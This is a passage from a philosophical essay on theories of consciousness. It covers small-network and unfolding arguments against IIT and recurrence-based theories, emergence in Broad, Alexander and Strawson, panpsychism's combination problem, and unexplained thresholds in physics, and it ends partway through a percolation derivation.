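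One way out is to say that only the actual sequence of states counts, not the unused possibilities, but then almost anything may run the program. Gidon and colleagues mention the old worry that even a rock passes through a series of states that someone could label as the steps of a computation.

The other way to answer Maudlin's argument is to accept that unused possibilities matter to experience. This is less strange than it sounds, because a system's capacities are physical facts about it now. Someone asleep in a locked room is confined even if they never try the door, because confinement depends on what they could do. Warmth depends instead on what is actually happening in and around them. Maudlin's argument is persuasive to people who think experience is like warmth in this respect.

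Integrated information theorists openly take the second way. They calculate Φ from all the states a system could pass through, so a brain whose neurons are all silent could still have a high value, and switching on the device would lower Φ even if no current flowed. They don't find this paradoxical, though Gidon and colleagues call it counterintuitive for both them and functionalists. A theorist who thinks firing is what matters avoids this problem, because the firing is the same with the device on or off, but still faces the problem of the neurons in separate dishes.

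### Wiring without number

Suppose, then, that wiring matters. The next question is how much of it there has to be. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, went through several proposed conditions for consciousness and looked for the smallest network that meets each one:

| Proposed condition | A network that meets it |
|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Two neurons, each connected to the other |
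| Synchronised or oscillating firing | Three connected neurons |
| Competition between neurons that settles into a stable, resonant state | Seven neurons: three inputs, three competitors and one that regulates them |
| A loop of perception and action | Two neurons that work a thermostat |

If any of these conditions is sufficient for experience, the network beside it has experience. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) later applied the same argument to global workspace theory in *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, pointing out that two outlying neurons connected to a small recurrent hub already form a workspace that broadcasts. Phua's agents, which have four memory slots, are close to a working example of such a small workspace.

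A theorist who does not want to credit two neurons with experience needs a further condition, and the obvious one is a minimum number of units, which the threshold theory includes. Herzog and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a line of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its immediate neighbours, should be more capable of experience than a line of three. Doerig and colleagues add that if millions of neurons all do the same thing, the network behaves like a single neuron. It is hard to say what the last 999,000 units contribute in a ring of a million that all fire in step at 40 hertz, yet that ring would satisfy the threshold theory.

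Another possible addition is complexity. Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman had proposed a measure that is high when the neurons in a group interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest of the network, and the group has many possible states. Herzog and colleagues describe nine neurons that score well on it. The neurons form three groups of three, with weak connections between the groups. Each neuron's state is a string of *p* binary digits, so it has 2^*p* possible states. The three neurons in a group settle on the same first digit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, the second in 50, the third in 25, and so on. Since 100 + 50 + 25 + … never reaches 200, they settle on all *p* digits in under 200 milliseconds, however large *p* is.

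The construction works on paper, but it depends on neurons with unlimited numbers of states and no minimum reaction time. This moves the complexity inside the units, each of which would presumably contain many smaller parts. So the example shows that counting units is a poor way to measure complexity, but not that a simple physical system could be complex.

Adding attention or cognition does not explain experience any better. A few extra cells can give a model network an attention signal, and a basic calculator can compute the square root of 2 faster than most people, presumably without experiencing anything.

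Some theorists accept that very small networks have experience. Lamme is willing to grant them an extremely faint one, and integrated information theorists accept that two neurons in a loop have some. But if a few neurons are enough, a human brain contains billions of networks that qualify, and these theorists must explain why there seems to be one experience and not billions. Even when two three-neuron networks are joined, they must say whether there is one subject, two, or a larger number that overlap.

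The small network argument relies on our reluctance to believe that two neurons feel anything, and nobody has observed that they do not. Doerig and colleagues concede that there are no clear cases of small networks to test a theory against. They use this point against those who accept tiny conscious systems, arguing that any rule for which networks qualify must then be arbitrary. The argument is strongest against theorists who share our reluctance, because they need their theory to predict a minimum size. The molecular account of liquidity does this, since a single water molecule has no others to slide past. A theory on which experience consists in recurrent signalling gives no comparable reason for a minimum size, since two neurons can signal recurrently just as a billion can.

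### Function without recurrence

The argument so far has taken it for granted that loops do something that other wiring could not. In one sense they do not. Imagine a recurrent network of two units, A and B. At each step, A switches on if it receives an input or if B was on at the previous step. B then copies A, and B is the output. B starts switched off. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the inputs at the first and second steps, then:

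- Step 1: A₁ = *x*₁, and B₁ = A₁.
- Step 2: A₂ = *x*₂ or B₁, and B₂ = A₂.

After two steps the output is on if either input was on. The loop has given the network a simple memory.

The same lines can also describe four separate units, A₁, B₁, A₂ and B₂, in a chain. A₁ receives the first input and passes its state to B₁. B₁ passes its state to A₂, which also receives the second input, and A₂ passes its state to B₂. Nothing travels backwards, so this is a *feed-forward* network, but its output is the same as the first network's for every pair of inputs. The chain needs two units for each step, so ten steps would take twenty units, and no finite chain could match the loop over an unlimited number of steps.

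Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, build an argument on this. Mathematicians have proved that networks with loops and networks without them can each approximate any relation between inputs and outputs as closely as we like. So for any recurrent network that behaves like a person in an experiment, some feed-forward network behaves in the same way. Their argument is directed at *causal structure theories*, which make experience depend on how a system's parts interact whatever the system does as a whole. They count IIT and recurrent processing theory among these, and the threshold theory belongs with them:

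1. The scientific evidence about consciousness consists of physical measurements that rest on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent system there is a feed-forward system that gives the same outputs, including the same reports, for the same inputs.
3. Without looking inside, no experiment can tell the two systems apart.
4. Looking inside does not help, because how internal activity relates to experience is the very thing the experiments are supposed to find out.
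5. Therefore, if a causal structure theorist accepts that the feed-forward system has experience, the theory is false, and if the theorist denies it, no experiment could support the denial.

They illustrate the dilemma with a surgeon who replaces the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feed-forward implant. The implant sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals the original tissue would have sent. The patient still enjoys music and says so, yet according to a causal structure theory, the patient might no longer experience sound.

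One can also raise a feed-forward network's Φ without changing its behaviour, by inserting a recurrent device with a high Φ and adding a further stage that cancels the device's effect on the output. Φ can be made as large as one likes this way. Doerig and colleagues say that, with a carefully chosen device, one could build a system that reports seeing a cat when, according to IIT, it is smelling ham.

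They do not deny that recurrence and measures related to Φ track consciousness in people. Recurrent networks usually need fewer neurons for the same task, so conscious brains may be recurrent because that helps them fit inside a skull. This would explain why an index like PCI works in patients, even if experience does not depend on recurrence.

A natural reply is that the unfolded network is not really equivalent, because it is so much bigger. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, remove the difference in size. They show that some systems with feedback have feed-forward counterparts with exactly as many states, which follow one another in the same order. (A philosophical zombie behaves like a conscious being but has no experience.) A toy case gives the idea. Both of the following devices have two on-off units and cycle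 for ever through four states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First device | 00 | 01 | 11 | 10 |
| Second device | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |

In the first device, the left unit takes on the right unit's last value, and the right unit takes on the opposite of the left unit's last value, so the two units form a loop. In the second device, the right unit flips every time, and the left unit flips whenever the right one was on, so signals pass only from right to left. The devices differ only in which pairs of digits stand for states 3 and 4. Hanson and Walker find that this kind of relabelling can take Φ from above zero to exactly zero. They conclude that any acceptable measure of consciousness should give the same value to both devices in such a pair.

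A weakness of the example is that each unit in the second device has to store its own last value, and an electronic circuit that stores a value usually contains a small feedback loop. The device may therefore still have feedback inside its units, even though it has none between them.

### Are input and output the right level of comparison?

Defenders of IIT accept most of the mathematics. Tononi and Koch had already written in 2014 that a feed-forward system which reproduced a person's behaviour would be a "perfect" zombie, with a Φ of zero. But the defenders reject the idea that two systems with the same inputs and outputs are equivalent in every way that matters. *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blog account of one such defence, reports their view that we can fairly use what we know about the inside of a human head when judging whether something else is conscious.

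This objection attacks premise 4, and it has some merit. Each of us knows of one conscious system, and we can find out how it is built. If a machine answers questions as we do but is built completely differently, we have some reason to doubt that it is conscious. The reason is weak, because a brain differs from the machine in thousands of ways and we don't know which of them matter. Still, scientists often extend a theory from cases they can check to cases they can't, and premise 4 seems to rule this out only for consciousness.

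Premise 4 also threatens theories that Doerig and colleagues want to protect. They say the unfolding argument spares workspace theory because a feed-forward network can still broadcast, by copying the contents of the workspace from layer to layer so that other processes can consult whichever layer they need. But a system could match a person's inputs and outputs without broadcasting anything. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar describes a version of Ned Block's "Blockhead", in which a computer running an enormous set of spreadsheets controls a human body. It looks up the current state of the sense organs in one column, reads the next movement from a second, and finds in a third which sheet to open next. If outputs are the only admissible evidence, no experiment could show that this computer lacks experience, and workspace theorists who deny it experience are in the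 same position as Tononi and Koch.

Pelczar argues that any system with the same input-output properties as a human brain would have the same experiences, whatever happened between input and output. He contrasts this with the more common form of functionalism, in which internal processing matters too. Chalmers's definition of functional organisation includes that processing, so unfolding a network changes its functional organisation, as does Hanson and Walker's relabelling, but replacing neurons one at a time with chips that play the same causal role leaves it unchanged. A functionalist can therefore hold that replacing the neurons would preserve experience but unfolding the network would not.

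Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer their critics with a different argument. If experience can vary while everything a person says stays the same, reports of experience are not reliable evidence about it. But IIT starts from axioms about what experience is like, which rest on such reports, so they argue that anyone who accepts the theory loses the grounds for its axioms. This is a serious objection, but someone can resist it if they think that reports are reliable in human beings, whose brains all have much the same structure, and unreliable only in artificial systems built to imitate them.

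### Which parameters are still candidates?

These arguments count less against causal organisation than against firing or the number of units. Those who favour it must accept that unused capacities affect experience, and that outward behaviour may not reveal whether an unfamiliar system has experiences. Both claims are uncomfortable, but it is harder to believe that an experience of green could be spread across neurons in separate dishes.

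None of these cases varies the firing rate. But a brain that ran at half speed would keep its organisation, so someone who thinks experience depends on organisation has no reason to expect it to stop at 39 hertz. A defender of the 40 hertz figure would need to explain what a slower brain loses besides speed.

Whether a condition is ad hoc depends on the theory it is added to. Someone who identifies experience with an electromagnetic field has a reason to say that neurons must lie close together, because scattering them changes the field. The same condition is ad hoc in a theory about firing if its only purpose is to rule out scattered brains. A minimum of one million units is ad hoc in the threshold theory because the theory includes nothing that a million units can do and a thousand cannot. Without the one-million-unit and 40 hertz requirements, the theory would require only that units affect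 one another in loops, so two neurons connected in a loop would be enough.

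## Could experience simply appear, with no reason why?

A defender of the threshold theory could say that its conditions bring experience for no further reason. The British philosophers C. D. Broad and Samuel Alexander gave answers of this kind in the 1920s. Strawson argued in 2006 that such an answer makes no sense, and that anyone who thinks experience is physical should accept that the smallest constituents of matter already involve experience.

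### Broad's archangel

Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, begins by arguing that knowing how each part behaves on its own is never enough to predict how a whole will behave. Suppose one tap delivers 5 litres a minute and another delivers 3. With both on, a tank might not gain 8 litres a minute, because taps on the same pipe can slow each other down. We also need a law of composition, a rule for working out what the parts do together from what they do separately. We learn such rules by observing wholes.

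Springs and rigid bodies follow the same rules in clocks as everywhere else, so a person who had never seen a clock could predict how it would run from a description of its construction. A property is emergent in Broad's sense when no one could predict it from rules that hold for other wholes. His main example from chemistry was silver chloride. As far as anyone then knew, a chemist could study silver, chlorine and all their other compounds without learning how silver chloride behaves, and would have to examine a sample to find out.

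Broad calls a law that connects one level of organisation to the next in this way a *trans-ordinal law*. Such a law states that anything with certain parts in a certain arrangement has a certain further property, and the law does not follow from those of the lower level. Broad saw nothing mysterious or unscientific in this. Scientists can use a known trans-ordinal law to make predictions and plan experiments, like any other law. It is peculiar only in that they must observe an example of the higher level before they can discover it. If the threshold theory were true and had no further explanation, it would be a trans-ordinal law.

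To separate emergence from ordinary ignorance, Broad then imagined a mathematical archangel who can do any calculation and see the structure of atoms. If chemistry is not emergent, the archangel can deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen combine to form ammonia, and that ammonia dissolves readily in water. He can also deduce what ammonia does to the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it. But he cannot deduce that these changes come with a smell, let alone that particular smell, unless he has smelled ammonia or someone has told him about it.

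Broad concluded that the laws connecting microscopic events with smells and colours are certainly emergent, whereas chemistry and biology only might have emergent laws. He also thought that each smell or colour would need its own law. We can describe a motion nobody has seen by giving its direction and speed, but we could not form the idea of sky-blue just by thinking about other colours. The threshold theory supplies only one law, because it covers only whether there is experience.

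Chemists have since explained how elements bond, which makes silver chloride a poor example of emergence. Smart (2006), in *Ockhamist Comments on Strawson*, complains that Broad seemed unaware that scientists were already working on the chemical bond. This is a little unfair, since Broad claimed only that no general law was known, and thought it very probable that all atoms consist of charged particles. Still, the example is a warning against moving from "nobody can deduce this" to "nobody ever could". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charlie Dunbar Broad*, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held more generally in 1948 that calling something emergent describes the limits of our knowledge at the time, not the thing itself.

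Broad's archangel is meant to avoid this objection, because he already knows the finished physics. But we have to use our current concepts to judge what he could deduce. Even if Broad was right about what the archangel could deduce, the example shows only that the smell is something more than the chemistry. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the smell might belong to an immaterial mind, and Broad needed separate arguments to rule that out.

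### Alexander's natural piety

In the chapter *The Order of Empirical Qualities* of *Space, Time, and Deity* (1920), Alexander describes a world in which new qualities appear as matter becomes more complex. Life appears in certain chemical processes, and consciousness in certain living ones. He thinks these facts have no explanation, and that an investigator should accept them with "natural piety", a phrase from Wordsworth.

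Alexander's account of when consciousness appears is somewhat like the threshold theory. In *The Clue to Quality*, he says that a nervous process is conscious only if it has a sufficiently complex structure, is intense enough, and connects freely with the other processes that make up the mind. A process with the right structure could therefore be too weak to be conscious. He thought nobody could have predicted from physiology alone that a process meeting these conditions would be mental.

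Alexander held that a conscious process and the corresponding neural process are one process, which a person lives through from the inside and a physiologist observes from the outside. He thought this identity had no explanation. He also rejected the idea that consciousness does nothing, arguing that a neural process that stopped being conscious would no longer be the same neural process.

Natural piety can be bad advice if scientists follow it too early. Broad valued the opposite policy of always looking for an explanation in terms of the parts, because even a failed attempt usually reveals details that would otherwise be missed. But he also warned that people who are sure such an explanation exists tend to ignore or distort facts that don't fit, and he thought the worst cases were in the study of the mind.

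### Strawson's argument

Strawson thinks that piety is the wrong response, because unexplained emergence could not happen. Strawson, in *Why Physicalism Entails Panpsychism*, gives a summary in ten steps, which come down to these:

1. Experience is real and, like everything else that exists in space and time, it is physical.
2. Everything physical consists entirely of the same sorts of basic constituents, such as particles, fields or strings.
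3. If one thing emerges from another, something about the thing it emerges from must account for it.
4. Nothing about basic constituents that were wholly without experience could account for experience.
5. Therefore at least some basic constituents involve experience.

Strawson calls this conclusion *micropsychism*. He then goes further, to *panpsychism*, the view that all physical things involve experience at the basic level, because he thinks it would be odd if some of nature's basic constituents involved experience and others had none. He offers this as a good bet, not a proof.

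The argument is for people who already accept premise 1. In *Panpsychism?*, his long reply to his critics, Strawson (2006) stresses that it is conditional and concerns what else physicalists have to believe. He also defines "physical" in an unusual way. He points to tables, chairs and experiences, and uses the word for whatever general kind of thing they all are, without meaning that physics could describe everything. The philosopher Colin McGinn was among those who objected to this definition. Strawson admits that the definition risks being empty, but thinks this helps, because it stops people from assuming that they already know what matter is like.

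Premise 3 is easy to accept for ordinary cases of emergence. Water molecules that slide past one another simply are a liquid. Strawson adds the example of a thin layer of oil heated evenly from below, which forms a pattern of hexagonal cells of moving oil. The forces between the molecules explain why. We can follow these cases because we describe the whole and the parts in the same terms, such as size, mass and motion, so it is no more puzzling that molecules that are not liquid make up a liquid than that eleven players make up a cricket team.

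According to Premise 4, experience is different because nothing in a description of size, mass and motion covers how anything feels. Strawson looks for a comparison as extreme as the step from matter without experience to experience. He thinks that things with no size could not make up something that has a size, and that something in space could not arise from things that are not in space. But he knows that some physicists would disagree, and admits that he is relying on a gut feeling. He says he can offer only indirect support to anyone who questions his claim that experience cannot come from something without experience.

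The indirect support comes from the physicist Arthur Eddington, who observed in 1928 that physics deals only with instrument readings. It describes how an electron affects other things but not what the electron is in itself. We know more than this only about our own brains, and there we find experience. Eddington thought it rather silly to assume that matter is by nature unlike thought and then to wonder where thought comes from. If he was right, physics gives us no reason to reject panpsychism, though this does not show that panpsychism is true.

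### Is experience like liquidity?

The philosopher John Searle has long defended the comparison that Strawson rejects. He holds that brain processes cause consciousness, and that consciousness is a feature of the whole brain in the way that liquidity is a feature of water and transparency of glass. Although no single neuron is conscious, he thinks a conscious brain should seem no more mysterious than liquid water, whose individual molecules aren't wet.

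Comparing experience to a property like the transparency of glass does not remove the puzzle, because we can see why the molecules in a pane of glass must let light through but not why the neurons in a brain must produce experience. Searle himself accepts that scientists can set aside how water feels when they explain how it flows, but cannot set aside how pain feels when they explain pain. Levine found a similar difference between heat and pain.

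Strawson argues that experience is not puzzling in the way that life once was. In the nineteenth century many people thought that living things could not consist of lifeless matter alone, and biologists have since shown that they do. Strawson imagines a machine that copies a child atom by atom. Physics, chemistry and biology could explain how the copy grows, breathes and digests, he says, but not its experience. He also notes that many thinkers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries were happy to treat animal bodies as machines, yet found experience as puzzling as we do. This suggests that the two puzzles are different, though it does not show that nobody will ever solve the one about experience.

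### Could matter have a feature that we do not know about?

Strawson is clear that premise 4 is a claim about matter, and not only about what we can understand. He sometimes says that emergence must be intelligible to God, but he means only that something in the nature of the parts must make the whole what it is. Yet his evidence for premise 4 is mostly about what we can understand. He points out that we find nothing puzzling about liquidity but are baffled by the emergence of experience.

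Our bafflement about experience does not show, without further argument, that nothing about matter explains it. Someone who knows the outline of every piece in a jigsaw but has never seen the printed side cannot deduce the picture, even though the printing on the pieces accounts for it. Broad's archangel is in a similar position. He can see how atoms are arranged and how they move, so his failure to deduce the smell of ammonia shows at most that the smell does not follow from arrangement and movement.

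Strawson's own view of physics makes this a serious problem for him. In *Panpsychism?* he insists that we are deeply ignorant of the nature of things, especially non-experiential things. If we know so little about them, it is hard to see how we can be sure that they could not give rise to experience. McGinn bases his own position on this ignorance. He agrees that emergence cannot be brute, and holds that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness. But he thinks human minds may be unable to grasp that property, much as a dog cannot grasp algebra. On this view, panpsychism is not needed to explain experience.

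Strawson has a reply to anyone who says that matter has a hidden feature suited to producing experience, sometimes called a *proto-experiential* feature. If the feature is itself a kind of experience, even one very unlike ours, then panpsychism is right. If it is not, then experience still has to come from something that has none. But the second half of this reply repeats premise 4, which Strawson acknowledges rests on an intuition he has no argument for. Someone who doesn't share the intuition can accept premise 3 without accepting premise 4.

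### Is there anything left over to explain?

Smart rejects premise 4 for a different reason. He had complained as early as 1959 about the idea of basic laws that mention billions of neurons, and he thinks Strawson has invented the property that needs explaining. In his view, experiences are brain processes with no properties beyond those that science can describe. When a person sees a ripe tomato, the tomato is red but the experience is not. We can describe the experience only as the kind we have when a red tomato is in front of us in good light.

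Smart compares the mind to a radio. No single component can tune in to the BBC, but the whole set can, and an engineer could explain this from the wiring diagram and the physics of the components, with no need for an emergent law. Smart gives a similar account of being conscious of an experience. A driver on a familiar road can notice an approaching car and steer round it without being aware of noticing it. Smart suggests that the driver becomes conscious of seeing the car when one part of the brain forms a belief about what another part is doing.

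Strawson and Smart disagree about how much we learn about an experience by having it. Strawson holds that we learn at least part of its real nature, so someone with a toothache knows something about the ache that no description of nerves includes. Smart thinks we should be very suspicious of what introspection seems to show, and that we will learn from neuroscience what experience is. If he is right, there is no missing link. His account of the driver explains how a brain could come to have a belief about its own activity, but many people will say it leaves out what seeing the car was like.

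### Would brute emergence be a miracle?

Strawson argues that brute emergence would be a miracle every time it occurred, because nothing about the matter would account for the experience. He adds that the idea contradicts itself, because a miracle by definition violates a law of nature, while those who believe in emergence think that experience follows a law and appears whenever matter has the right arrangement.

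There is a contradiction only if "miracle" means the same thing throughout. Under the threshold theory, a system of 999,999 units gains experience when one more unit joins. The theory's law requires this, and it breaks no law of physics, because physics has no laws about experience. So it is not a miracle if a miracle is an event that breaks a law. If a miracle is instead an event with no reason in the nature of things, brute emergence is a miracle by definition, but nothing prevents such events from happening regularly.

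Strawson also warns that if emergence can be brute, nothing is ruled out. Base metal might turn into gold, or immaterial souls might arise from matter. We could no longer rule these things out just by thinking about matter, but we could still rule them out by observation, as chemists did with gold. An unexplained law can also be strict. Under the threshold theory, for example, no system that fires at 39 hertz can have experience, whether or not there is a reason for the threshold.

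Strawson is prepared to accept that a fundamental particle has its basic properties for no reason. He does not accept that a property could emerge for no reason from a large number of particles in a certain arrangement, because of what "emerge" means. He argues that a particle's basic properties do not come from anything else, whereas an emergent property comes from the parts and so must depend wholly on them.

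This may be right about the word, but a theorist can stop using it. In *Headaches have themselves*, a review of the book that collects Strawson's paper and the replies to it, Fodor suggests that some basic laws of nature may be about emergence. Laws about atoms explain laws about molecules, and laws about smaller things explain laws about atoms, but the explanations stop somewhere. Scientists usually expect them to stop at the laws about the smallest things, but Fodor sees no guarantee of this. It might be a basic law that when neurons come together in a certain way, there is a subject of experience. If Strawson calls that a miracle, Fodor asks why he wouldn't call every basic law one.

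Fodor admits that such a law would be shocking, because science has always assumed that laws about large things follow from laws about small ones. He also accepts that nobody could then explain why brains have experience. His reply therefore helps defend the claim that the threshold theory could be true, but not the claim that it explains experience.

Physicalists in Strawson's sense cannot easily accept Fodor's suggestion. They believe that experience is nothing more than the basic constituents in a certain arrangement, and a law that adds experience to the arrangement seems to bring in something more. They could reply that matter produces experience without constituting it, but Strawson objects that experience would then be new physical stuff with new energy, which would break the conservation laws. His argument assumes physicalism, however, so it does not apply to Chalmers's view that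 nature contains psychophysical laws in addition to those of physics.

### What would a Humean say?

Some philosophers would reject premise 3 because of their general view of laws and causes. *Humeans* about laws, named after David Hume, hold that laws are just patterns in what happens. When one billiard ball strikes another, the second ball always moves, but Humeans think nothing in the first ball's motion makes the second one move. If they are right, we should not demand something in the neurons that makes experience appear, because we never find anything like that in other cases of cause and effect.

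Strawson replies that this view misreads Hume. Hume wrote that anything may produce anything so far as we can tell by pure reasoning, which is a claim about what we can know. Later philosophers dropped the qualification and turned Hume's claim into one about the world. Hume usually states the qualification in the *Treatise*, which supports Strawson's reading. But the Humean view of laws could be correct even if Hume did not hold it.

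Humeans can still agree that liquidity has a kind of explanation that experience lacks, because the sliding of the molecules constitutes liquidity and does not cause it as a separate event. They will deny that this lack is suspicious only if the link between neurons and experience is causal. A physicalist who thinks that neurons constitute experience cannot use this defence, and has to explain the link in some other way.

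### Do small experiences add up to a large one?

Panpsychists don't have to explain how experience arises from matter that has none. But they do have to explain how the small experiences of many particles could combine into one person's experience, which is called the *combination problem*. William James gave a well-known illustration in 1890. Twelve people are each given one word of a twelve-word sentence. However hard they each think of their word, and however closely they stand together, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence.

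Fodor puts the point more simply. If you have one experience and I have another, there are two experiences, and there isn't a third made up of yours and mine. He sees no clear reason why a person and the particles in their brain should be different. In *Experiences Don't Sum*, one of the replies published with Strawson's paper in 2006, Philip Goff argues that the existence of many small subjects never guarantees that there is a larger one. If a thousand people in a stadium each have a slight headache, it doesn't follow that anything has a severe one. Goff concludes that Strawson is left with brute emergence after all, since nothing about the smaller subjects accounts for the larger one.

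Strawson raised the problem himself, citing James. He answers that the comparison with liquidity becomes useful again if particles have experience. We understand how liquids arise because we can explain them entirely in terms that apply to molecules. In the same way, human experience would arise from something that is already experience, although a particle's experience might be as unlike ours as an electron is unlike a brain. He adds that a few kinds of particle make up an enormous variety of bodies, so a few kinds of basic experience might make up an enormous variety of minds.

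This gives panpsychists some reason to hope for an explanation, but does not provide one. We understand liquidity because we can follow each step from the molecules to the liquid, and nobody can do this for experience. Strawson accepts that his proposal adds nothing to our detailed understanding, and that scientists could not test it. It is also doubtful whether being the same kind of thing is enough. Bricks can make up a wall because a wall can have bricks as parts, but a subject may not be the sort of thing that can have other subjects as parts.

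Panpsychists also need to say which collections of particles form a larger subject. Strawson does not believe that stones and tables have experiences of their own, though he thinks their particles do, and he leaves open whether living cells have them. Panpsychists could borrow a rule from the threshold theory and say that particles form a larger subject exactly when they meet its conditions. But then all three complaints about the theory would return. We could ask why firing in loops should join small experiences together, why the firing must reach 40 hertz, and how losing one unit could break up a single subject into an immense number of tiny ones.

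Sam Coleman argues in *The Real Combination Problem* (2014) that subjects cannot combine, because each has a point of view that excludes the others. If one small subject saw only red and another saw only blue, a larger subject that saw both colours would not share the point of view of either, since each of them saw one colour and nothing else. Coleman therefore proposes that the basic constituents are not subjects. They have qualities such as redness, but nobody is aware of these qualities until they form part of a suitable system.

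Strawson thinks that experience requires someone or something to have it. He remarks in *Panpsychism?* that if there could be pain without a subject, there would be no point in stopping it, because nobody would be suffering. But he doesn't think the subject has to be a lasting self. In what he calls the "thin" sense, a subject exists only while the experience does. Fodor takes this to mean that, at the basic level, each experience is its own subject. This makes the idea of vast numbers of tiny subjects less strange, but it does not explain how they combine. Coleman's view has the opposite difficulty. If nobody is aware of the basic qualities, then awareness arises from what has none, and Strawson's argument applies to awareness just as it did to experience.

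Panpsychists may be able to avoid combination. Strawson assumes for the sake of argument that there are many basic constituents, but he thinks cosmology gives serious reasons to doubt this, and that there may be just one basic thing, such as spacetime as a whole. A panpsychist could then say that the universe is the basic subject and that nothing needs to combine. But they would have to explain how a single vast experience could contain billions of separate people, each unaware of what the others feel, and that is no easier than explaining combination.

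A panpsychist might say that small experiences combine under certain conditions because of a basic law that has no explanation. This could be true, just as Fodor's law about neurons could be, but it conflicts with premise 3. Anyone who accepts an unexplained law of combination gives up the principle that Strawson used to rule out brute emergence, and needs some other reason to believe that particles have experience.

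## How do brute laws elsewhere in science compare?

Neither Fodor's law about neurons nor a panpsychist's law of combination would have an explanation. People who defend such laws often point out that scientists accept unexplained laws and numbers elsewhere. But their examples differ. Some numbers looked arbitrary when first measured, but physicists explained them decades later. Some thresholds follow from mathematics alone. A few laws and constants may have no explanation at all. How much the comparison helps the threshold theory depends on which of these its law resembles.

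### Numbers that physicists later explained

Hydrogen gas gives off light at a few sharply defined wavelengths when an electric current passes through it. By the 1880s physicists had measured four of these in the visible range precisely, but could not explain their values. Johann Balmer, who taught mathematics at a secondary school in Basel, looked for a pattern. In 1885 he reported that each of the four wavelengths was 364.56 nanometres (billionths of a metre), which he called the "fundamental number of hydrogen", multiplied by a simple fraction. The fraction is *m*²/(*m*² − 4), where *m* is 3 or any larger whole number. With *m* = 3 it is 9/5, which gives about 656 nanometres, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line. The table compares his formula with the modern measurements in LibreTexts' *The Hydrogen Spectrum*.

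| *m* | Fraction | Balmer's formula (nm) | Measured (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9/5 | 656.21 | 656.28 |
| 4 | 4/3 | 486.08 | 486.13 |
| 5 | 25/21 | 434.00 | 434.05 |
| 6 | 9/8 | 410.13 | 410.17 |
| 7 | 49/45 | 396.97 | 397.01 |

The values from Balmer's formula are all too small by about one part in 10,000, so the pattern was right and only the fundamental number was slightly off. Balmer calculated the line for *m* = 7 before learning from a colleague that observers had already found it. Even so, Rice remarks in *Balmer, Johann Jakob* that there was no obvious reason for the formula to work so well.

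Niels Bohr explained Balmer's formula in 1913 by proposing that the electron in a hydrogen atom can occupy only certain orbits, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that its energy in orbit *n* is −13.6/*n*² electronvolts. When the electron drops to a lower orbit, it gives off the difference in energy as light. A drop from orbit 3 to orbit 2 releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9), or about 1.89 electronvolts, as light with a wavelength of about 656 nanometres. Balmer's *m* is therefore the number of the orbit the electron leaves, and the 4 in his formula is the square of 2, the number of the orbit where it lands. Bohr could also calculate the fundamental number from the electron's mass and charge, Planck's constant and the speed of light, which physicists had measured in other ways.

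Bohr did not know why electrons should keep to these orbits, so he had replaced an unexplained formula about hydrogen with an unexplained rule about electrons. But his rule covered more than the formula did, since it also gave the spectral lines of ionised helium, some of which astronomers had attributed to hydrogen. Physicists replaced the rule with quantum mechanics in the 1920s.

Superconductors are closer to the threshold theory because they involve a sudden switch. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes and his colleagues in Leiden cooled mercury with liquid helium and found that its electrical resistance vanished at about 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. Lead does the same at about 7.2 degrees. A law that merely stated these temperatures would have been open to all three complaints about the threshold theory, because nobody knew why cold should remove resistance at all, why mercury's figure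 was 4.2, or why the change was so abrupt.

John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer answered all three questions with one theory in 1957. An electron moving through a metal pulls the nearby atoms slightly towards it, and this distortion attracts a second electron. At low temperatures electrons pair up in this way, and the pairs settle into a single shared state. Disturbing that state takes a minimum amount of energy, so the small collisions that normally slow a current have no effect. Warming the metal breaks up the pairs, and at the critical temperature the shared state disappears. That temperature depends on how the atoms vibrate and how strongly their vibrations bind the electrons together. The theory also explained why heavier isotopes of mercury lose their resistance at slightly lower temperatures, which experimenters had discovered in 1950.

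In 1986 physicists discovered that some copper oxides become superconductors at much higher temperatures than the materials known before, and they still do not agree why. They expect the behaviour of the electrons to explain these temperatures, and don't treat them as brute facts. An optimist could take the same attitude to the threshold theory, and say that it is at the stage superconductivity had reached in 1911, when physicists had observed it but could not yet explain it.

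Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, argues that past successes of this sort give no support to the optimist, because the earlier puzzles were all about the observable behaviour of physical objects. Resistance is a matter of how much current flows at a given voltage, so a full account of how the electrons move already includes it. The same is true of the wavelengths of Balmer's lines. Bohr's derivation gives a wavelength of 656 nanometres for one of them, but it does not explain why light of that wavelength looks red.

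Chalmers's reply is stronger against the hope that a mechanism will link physical processes to experience than against the hope that one will explain why the threshold has a particular value and why the change is sudden. In 1911 the temperature of 4.2 degrees looked as arbitrary as 40 hertz does in the threshold theory, and it turned out to have an explanation. But nobody in 1911 had a reason to think that all the facts about the electrons might leave the resistance undetermined. Chalmers thinks we do have a reason to think the physical facts might leave experience undetermined, because we can coherently imagine any physical process taking place without it.

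### A threshold that follows from a definition

Some thresholds need no experiment. Take a large number of units and link pairs of them at random, so that each unit has *c* links on average. Call a group of units a connected cluster if one can travel between any two of them along links. When *c* is below 1, the network consists of small fragments. When *c* rises above 1, one giant cluster contains a sizeable share of all the units. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi worked out this behaviour around 1960. A short argument gives the size of the giant cluster:

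1. Let *S* be the share of units that belong to the giant cluster. A unit picked at random is then outside it with probability 1 − *S*.
2. A unit is outside the giant cluster only if none of its links leads to a unit inside, because a single such link would make it a member.
3. On average, a unit has *cS* links to units inside. Because the links fall at random, the probability that it has no such link is e^(−*cS*), where e is about 2.718.
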